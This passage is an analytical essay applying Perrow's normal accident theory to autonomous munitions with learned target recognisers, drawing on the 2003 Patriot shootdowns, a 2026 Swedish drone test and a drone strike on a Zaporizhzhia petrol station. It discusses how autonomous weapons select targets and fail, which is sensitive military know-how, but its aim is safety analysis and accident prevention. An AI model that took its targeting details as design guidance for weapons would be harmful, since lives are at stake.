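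The table scores two versions of the same munition on Perrow's eight indicators. One version uses hand-written recognition and guidance, and the other uses learned recognition and guidance. Both keep written engagement rules. The scores are judgements based on the evidence about each component, not measurements.

| Indicator | Rule-based chain | Learned chain | How much depends on design |
|---|---|---|---|
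| Proximity | Low: programmers choose which measurements to use, though templates can include nearby ground | Medium: training can link a label to whatever surrounds the vehicle | Much: developers can vary the backgrounds in training |
| Common-mode connections | Medium: copies share every fault, and separate programmers make some of the same mistakes | High: networks trained on the same images share many errors | Much: different sensors and separate data reduce the overlap |
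| Interconnected subsystems | Medium: each stage relies on the one before | High with several networks, because retraining one alters the next one's input; low with a single network, because few interfaces remain | Much: designers decide which stages to merge |
| Limited substitutions | Low: an engineer can add a template or change a limit | High: a new network needs suitable images and new thresholds | Some: crews can keep a tested older version |
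| Feedback loops | Medium: the detector steers the sensor | High: the loop can prolong errors that are harder to foresee, and strikes may supply training data | Much: frozen weights and independently checked labels weaken these effects |
| Multiple and interacting controls | High: a new exception can change what older rules do | Medium: few settings remain on board, but training settings affect one another | Some: engineers can test settings in combination |
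| Indirect information | Medium: operators infer an object's identity, but from measurements they understand | High: operators must judge a label's reliability from a score | Some: the screen can also show measurements and warnings |
| Limited understanding | Medium: engineers can trace one error but cannot foresee every combination of rules | High for recognition, because nobody can list its errors from the weights; lower for a small controller, because engineers can prove limits on it | Little for recognition, much for control |

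Learned components do clearly better on one of Perrow's indicators, interacting controls, and possibly better on interconnected subsystems, but they do worse on most of the others. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because Perrow did not say how much each indicator should count, and a few hidden connections may matter more than many visible ones. The comparison also assumes that rules can do the task. If recognising a tank under a camouflage net took 10,000 rules, the rule-based chain should score worse on limited understanding.

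Better design could lower most of the learned chain's high scores, but two would be hard to reduce. Engineers cannot foresee a recogniser's errors well, and operators have little besides a score to judge it by. Both problems come from recognition, so a designer who wants the benefits of learning with fewer hidden interactions has reason to restrict what the recogniser can decide.

### A learned recogniser inside plain limits

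In January 2026, according to InternetUA, a small BAE Systems drone running software from the start-up Scaleout Systems flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and started the run, and a standby pilot did not need to intervene. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

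The software was a small model running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a compact onboard computer. Downing (2026) reports in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that it needed no outside communication, but the team kept a link open throughout the exercise. One successful strike is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails 95 percent of the time could still pass a single test.

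A boundary drawn on a map can still limit errors that nobody has foreseen. Suppose a munition could search 25 square kilometres containing 75 evenly spread civilian vehicles, and its recogniser mislabels 2 percent of them as tanks. On average it would find 1.5 false targets. If a commander restricts the search to one square kilometre, it contains only 3 vehicles, and the average falls to 0.06. The calculation does not depend on why the recogniser makes mistakes, and the commander can check the boundary before launch.

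Run-time assurance rests on similar reasoning when it limits height or speed without examining the policy. Narrowing the type of target can also help. InternetUA reports that Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars by itself. Software can compare radar signals with a stored library, so a weapon restricted to such targets may not need a learned recogniser.

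A boundary restricts where the munition attacks, but it doesn't make the munition less likely to mislabel a tractor inside it as a target. The rule also depends on other parts of the weapon, including navigation. If jamming shifts the munition's estimated position by 300 metres, it may attack a vehicle 300 metres outside the real boundary even though the check passes. Designers can leave a margin for ordinary navigation errors, but a 300-metre margin on every side would reduce a one-kilometre square to 16 percent of its area.

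A moving target can cross the boundary after the software has checked its position. A truck 40 metres inside the boundary, driving towards it at 8 metres a second, will cross it in 5 seconds, well before the end of the 12-second dive in the earlier example, but a check made only at the start of the dive would still pass. The software must therefore either repeat the check during the dive, while the munition can still pull away, or predict the truck's path from its track. Both methods make the simple rule also depend on accurate output from the tracker.

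## Misperception as component failure or system accident

When a munition attacks a bus that its recogniser labelled a tank, its developers need to know what kind of accident it was. If one part failed, they can improve that part. If several faults combined in a way nobody expected, a better recogniser may not prevent the next accident, which could involve a different combination. Removing connections between parts, or giving people more time to intervene, might then help more.

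### Three questions to ask of an accident

Perrow's definitions suggest three questions:

1. Did more than one thing fail?
2. Had the designers anticipated the sequence?
3. Could the operators understand it in time to stop it?

An accident is a system accident if several failures interacted in a way that the designers did not expect and the operators could not understand. It is a component failure accident if only one thing failed, or if several failures followed a sequence the designers expected. The criterion about operators comes from Perrow's account of interactive complexity and is awkward to apply to weapons. A munition without a radio link has no operator to understand its failures, even if they would have been easy to understand. A fairer test is whether a trained operator with the weapon's video and status readings would have understood them.

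A wrong label from a recogniser can be part of either a component failure accident or a system accident. Suppose a recogniser labels a coach as a tank and the munition attacks it, with everything else working normally. This is a component failure accident, because only one thing failed. Now suppose the recogniser makes the same mistake, but the coach is outside the permitted search area and a navigation fault makes it appear to be inside. The operator also sees an old video frame because the radio link is congested, and approves the attack. If nobody had considered this combination, and the operator could not recognise it in the few seconds available, this is a system accident.

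### Whether the network is one part or many

The answers also depend on what counts as a part. A single weight has no function of its own, so it can hardly fail, but interpretability research suggests that many neurons do have a recognisable one. Suppose a recogniser's last step uses three neurons that respond to gun barrels, tank tracks and churned mud, each giving 1 or 0. It computes s = 2 × barrel + 2 × tracks + 2 × mud − 3 and converts s into a confidence score with the logistic function. The weapon attacks if the score is above 0.9.

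A tractor carrying a long pipe crosses a muddy field. The mud neuron responds correctly, which by itself gives a score of 0.27. If the barrel neuron responds to the pipe as if it were a gun, the score rises to 0.73, still too low for an attack. If the tracks neuron also responds to the tractor's shadow as if it were tracks, the score reaches 0.95.

The same misperception can look like a component failure or a system accident, depending on what an investigator counts as a part. If the whole network is one part, the wrong label is a single failure. An investigator who counts neurons as parts finds two failures, neither enough to cause an attack alone, that combined in a way no designer planned.

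Perrow knew of this difficulty. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* quotes him as saying that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem", and recommends repeating the analysis with the line drawn in different places. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that treating a large model as a single component only seems to reduce the number of interactions, because the model combines many components and inputs.

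If each neuron counts as a component, however, nearly every wrong label becomes a system accident, because most of a network's outputs depend on many neurons in combinations that designers never planned. The category would then no longer help anyone choose a remedy. Counting the whole network as one component is more useful for classifying accidents, since the network is usually the smallest part that developers can test against a stated requirement and replace. Examining neurons is still useful for finding out why the network failed.

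### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies approaching objects and can recommend or begin an engagement. Its classification logic was rule-based in 2003, so its accidents during the invasion of Iraq show that misperception can cause deaths even in a system without any learned component.

In the first, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 22, 23 or 24 March (accounts differ), killing both crew members. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, identifies three failures. The computer misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The friend-or-foe system, which lets friendly aircraft identify themselves by radio, did not work. The operator then accepted the computer's classification and authorised the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by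 military AI applications* adds that, according to the British inquiry, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact headquarters through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

Several things therefore failed, and the crew had only about a minute to decide. It is harder to say whether the designers had anticipated the sequence. They expected the computer to misidentify some aircraft, so they provided friend-or-foe identification and human approval. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and Scharre reports that Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

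The Tornado's loss was a component failure accident if "anticipated" has its ordinary meaning, because the safeguards failed one after another because of known weaknesses. It might qualify as a system accident if a failure counts as anticipated only when people have built a response to it into the design, procedures and training, as Perrow's reply about Three Mile Island implies. Scharre treats the loss as a normal accident.

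The second shootdown fits Perrow's theory better. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot batteries stayed on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April, a battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and tracked the same aircraft. According to Scharre, the operator switched the battery to "ready" in case it had to fire, but it was in automatic mode and launched immediately. The missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why it hit the jet, though its seeker may have locked onto it.

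On this account, the false track, the operator's misunderstanding of the firing mode and the missile's course towards the jet had no planned connection. The standby order was a precaution, but it also introduced the step that triggered the launch. Ding disputes much of the case for calling the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but accepts that this one fits the theory best.

Brookings, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, gives a different version, in which the computer recommended firing and the operator approved without independently checking the information. If that is right, the accident was more like the Tornado's, because a weak human check let a bad classification through. Whether it was a component failure or a system accident under Perrow's theory depends on which version is correct.

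Both accidents also illustrate what Perrow meant by "normal". Sixty Patriot batteries were in Iraq while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If the risk of a shootdown were one in a million per observation, the chance of at least one in two million observations would be 86 percent. By Scharre's count, the Patriots made only 11 engagements, two of which killed friendly aircrew.

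A learned classifier would mainly have made mistakes harder for designers to anticipate. Engineers could work out from written rules which speeds and flight paths the computer would mistake for a missile's, and warn pilots to avoid them, but testing a neural network would show them only a sample of its mistakes. The missing communications equipment and the misunderstood firing mode would have been just as dangerous with either kind of classifier.

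### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Most of the public evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarize it. The table separates what investigators reported finding from what they or others inferred.

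| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Investigators' examination of wreckage |
| The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals | Ukrainian investigators' account |
| Drones of this type carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type |
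| The computer held images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target | Ukrainian experts' reading of unencrypted data |
| The drone chose its final target without a person | Inference from the hardware, the data and the radio silence |
| It was looking for propane tanks | Inference from its destination and its reported training |
| It failed to get round a building near the petrol station | Account by Ukrainian officials and experts |
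| It mistook something else for a propane tank | No reported finding |

The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, because a drone with no antenna could not have received an operator's choice of target in flight. That evidence is harder for outsiders to check for the drone that killed the three people, because, as Meduza points out, the newspaper's article shows only the wreckage of other drones.

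The reports describe one failure, in getting round the building. Several faults could have caused it, such as an error in the estimated position or a late turn. It is also possible that no component failed. Suppose the camera's line of sight to the tanks cleared the corner of the building by half a metre, but the drone's wing extended three-quarters of a metre to each side. The recogniser could have identified the tanks correctly and the guidance steered straight at them, and the wing would still have struck the wall.

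Without flight data, nobody can tell which of these happened or whether the designers had anticipated it. No operator could have intervened, but there is no sign that the failure would have been hard to understand. The event can provisionally be classed as a component failure accident, and the reports do not support calling it a recognition error or a system accident.

Even the word "accident" is open to dispute. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as unintended harm to people, including harm at a time or place its users did not intend. The attackers did choose the petrol station, and an explosion of its propane tanks could have killed people there too.

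### Who has applied Perrow to autonomous weapons

Scharre argues that greater autonomy makes an accident worse mainly by delaying when a person can stop it. Suppose a battery with 16 missiles mistakes friendly aircraft for enemies and fires every 30 seconds. If its crew stops it after 45 seconds, it has fired twice. Without a crew, it can fire all 16. In Iraq, operators failed to prevent the first launches but kept a long series from following.

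UNIDIR also expects machine learning to add hidden interactions. Its paper draws on earlier work by John Borrie, who took part in the expert meeting behind it. Among the reasons it gives are that a network's parameters are opaque, its output is hard to predict and its behaviour has not been formally proved. Some of these reasons have weakened. Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks in 2017, and a frozen recogniser normally gives the same output for the same input. UNIDIR also describes machine-learning systems as tightly coupled because many rely on a single opaque network. In Perrow's sense, though, coupling depends on how much time and slack remain after the network produces its output.

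Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, repeats the claim that formal proofs are impossible, but makes a stronger point that near misses can go unnoticed. A pilot who narrowly avoids a collision knows it and can report it. But if a recogniser scores a bus at 0.89 for "tank" and the threshold is 0.90, the munition flies on and nobody notices how close it came to attacking. Developers can find such cases by logging scores, but they would not find every danger this way, because a bus that scores 0.30 today might score 0.95 in snow. Maas also expects military competition to increase the risk, since it rewards speed and discourages rivals from sharing safety lessons.

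Unlike UNIDIR, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, by Williams and Yampolskiy, attributes the greater danger of autonomous weapons to the harm they can do rather than to new kinds of failure. It reasons that a machine designed to kill can do more damage when something goes wrong. The experiments on radar recognisers support UNIDIR's view, because a network that learns to identify vehicles partly from the ground around them relies on a connection that few programmers would write into a rule.

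These writers argue from theory and past incidents rather than from accident rates. They give good reasons to expect system accidents in autonomous weapons, but they don't show how often a learned component would cause one.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Dulac and colleagues argue against Perrow that accidents can happen without any part failing, and they use the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs produced false signals when they unfolded during descent, as engineers knew such legs could. The software interpreted these signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified, but nobody had accounted for how the legs' signals would affect the software.

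Learned components are prone to this, as when a better detector makes an unchanged tracker produce more false tracks. Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machine they control, had a related problem in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes how such a controller could work well for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate. While conditions were steady, it received too little information, so its model of the machine became less accurate. The oscillation supplied new information, and the controller corrected its model and became stable again. A weapon that adapted in flight could fail in the same way even if no part was broken.

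A defender of Perrow could reply that the lander's design failed, since the software had no instruction to ignore signals from the unfolding legs. This reply preserves Perrow's definition, but it weakens his distinction between component failures and system accidents, because if every missing requirement counts as a failure, investigators can find as many failures as they like after any accident.

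Dulac and colleagues also think engineers can design many hazards away without predicting every cause. Lifeboats are useful whatever makes the ship sink. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the same field.

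The best reply is that simpler designs have drawbacks, as Dulac and colleagues acknowledge. Circling again before an attack loosens the coupling but may let the target escape, and a ship's crew under missile attack cannot delay in this way. In a passage that Scharre quotes, Perrow wrote that the choices for systems he considered too dangerous were to accept the risk, shut them down or "radically redesign them".

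### Mistaken beliefs built into a design

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, proposed another category, the epistemic accident, after studying Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 whose fuselage tore open over Hawaii in 1988. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, attributes the failure to a misunderstanding of how aluminium weakens under a particular combination of manufacturing flaws, rivets and salty air. The designers had never tested that combination, and the safety tests missed it because they relied on the same assumptions.

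An epistemic accident happens because experts held a mistaken belief for good reasons, and one such belief is enough to cause it. Perrow would therefore class it as a component failure accident, a kind he considered avoidable, but Downer argues that it may be just as unavoidable as a system accident. Testers can control only a limited number of conditions, and they can never be certain they have included every one that matters.

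This is a good explanation for some confident errors by recognisers. Suppose an army introduces a paint that unexpectedly changes how its trucks look in infrared. An opponent's recogniser was trained and tested only on images of trucks without the paint. Its developers get no warning from its high test score, because their assumption that those images represent real trucks shaped both the training and the test.

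The account fits less well when developers had reason to doubt the belief. Researchers have known about background shortcuts for two decades, so a developer who ignores them now cannot blame a lack of knowledge. Downer makes a similar concession about the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose flood defences were too low for the 2011 tsunami. The defences reflected the best earthquake science when the plant was built, but arguably no longer did by the time of the disaster.

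Downer adds that once experts have identified the mistaken belief behind an accident, they should be able to prevent the same accident from happening again. This is less true of neural networks, because retraining a recogniser on painted trucks, for example, can make it worse at other tasks.

### Hazards that people already knew about

Another objection is that many supposedly unforeseeable accidents had causes that were known beforehand. *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, argues that before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people knew of the hazards but organisations did not act on them. It blames factors such as tight schedules, incentives to release products and reluctance to hear bad news.

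One of its examples closely resembles reusing a recogniser. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX was safe, partly on the grounds that it had worked in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. A manufacturer could make the same mistake by presenting a recogniser's good results on one drone as evidence that it will work on another drone with a different camera.

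Perrow replied, about Three Mile Island, that the important warnings stand out only in hindsight. That is persuasive for an isolated memo, but not for a fault that recurs in exercises, like the Patriot's trouble with friend-or-foe identification.

Ding traces the cause further back, to how armed forces buy software. Contractors often use a waterfall process, in which they settle the requirements, then design, write and test the software in that order. Operators may not use it until major changes are too expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays, leaves weaknesses undiscovered and makes known faults hard to correct.

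In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave the correction low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. By the three questions, this was a component failure accident, and closer contact between developers and crews might have prevented it.

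Software design also contributed to the loss of the Iranian airliner in 1988. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used earlier naval systems in combat, wanted Aegis to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The *Vincennes* had no such indicator, so its crew had to compare successive altitude readings during a fight. They reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. According to Ding, the Navy's 153-page investigation never mentions the company that developed the system.

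Ding concedes that operators cannot foresee every use of a system, even when they are consulted well, and ghost tracks would have been difficult to discover during development. Ding's proposed remedy is short development cycles in which operators' complaints quickly lead to changes. This works well for a display or a written rule, but less well for a learned recogniser, because each new version requires testing and relearning.

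### What a good organisation can prevent

According to high-reliability theory, the best-known rival to Perrow's theory, some organisations operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. Its supporters have studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and attribute the good records to constant training, overlapping checks, a shared commitment to safety and giving people on the spot the authority to act.

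Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations avoided system accidents because their systems were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Their staff knew nearly everything about the technology, and carriers in peacetime could delay or divert aircraft. Nobody understands a large recogniser that well. UNIDIR also doubts that a good safety culture among operators is enough if the weapon acts mostly beyond their control.

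A supporter could respond that crews do not need to understand a network to manage its limits. *Unsafe at any AUC* accepts that good organisational practices can sometimes keep a system safe even if its components are unreliable. A unit could record every wrong label, share the list before each mission and stop using the recogniser when the pattern of errors changes.

The carriers' practice of letting even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing could also help. Dulac and colleagues note that junior sailors cannot order a landing. An armed force could similarly let anyone watching a munition's video cancel an attack but let only a commander authorize one, though this rule would not help a ship under missile attack.

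### Which account fits which failure

No single account covers everything that can go wrong with a learned component. The table matches examples to the account that explains each best.

| Failure | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label, a navigation fault and a delayed video frame combine in an attack | Perrow | Several failures interact in a way nobody planned |
| A better detector produces more false tracks | Dulac and colleagues | Each component meets its own specification |
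| A recogniser misreads vehicles with a new paint whose effect nobody suspected | Downer | Training and testing share a reasonable but mistaken belief |
| A manufacturer fields a recogniser despite repeated errors in snow | *Unsafe at any AUC* | People knew of the hazard and did not act |
| An operator approves a wrong label because the display omits the vehicle's length | Ding | Developers did not learn in time what operators needed |
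| A crew repeats an error that another crew reported the day before | High-reliability theory | The organisation failed to pass on what it knew |

The choice of explanation matters because the remedies differ. More crew training will not reveal an unknown effect of paint, and more varied training images will not correct a misleading display. But one accident can have several explanations. The Tornado's loss involved a known fault, crews who trusted the computer too much, and a development process that had not fixed the fault.

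Perrow's theory is useful for explaining why the rest of a weapon fails to catch a wrong label, especially when safeguards depend on one another or leave no time for a person to intervene. It is usually not the best guide to an isolated wrong label.

### Whether Perrow's theory can be tested

Critics also complain that Perrow's terms are too vague. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list "ambiguity about key concepts" among the limitations of both theories. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the difference between simple and complex interactions ultimately subjective, because a process that once seemed complex can become easy to follow with experience. Updating a recogniser could therefore make a weapon more complex for its crew even if the weapon's design stayed the same.

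The claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to disprove, since a system that has had no accident may just not have run for long enough. The claim may also have little practical importance. If a type of weapon averages one system accident per million hours of use, and a force uses it for 10,000 hours a year over 20 years, there is an 82 percent chance that the force has no such accident in that time.

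The three questions can make the theory more testable if investigators settle the disputed terms beforehand. Before a weapon enters service, its developers could write down what counts as a part and which sequences of failures they expect. After an accident, people who did not design the weapon could compare what happened with that record. This would prevent anyone from changing the definitions or expectations afterwards to suit a favoured theory.

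Comparing accident rates would still be hard. Perrow put system accidents at 5 to 10 percent of accidents in nuclear plants. If the share were 5 percent for rule-based weapons and 10 percent for learned ones, investigators would need about 435 accidents with each kind of weapon to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and no armed force is likely to publish that many.

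A more practical test would use a simulator. Engineers could choose 20 minor faults, such as a dirty lens or a late radar reading, and introduce them one at a time and then in all 190 pairs. They would count the pairs that caused an unsafe attack when neither fault did so alone and nobody had predicted the result. Running the same test on a rule-based and a learned version of one weapon would show which had more of these hidden interactions, at least among the faults the engineers thought to include.
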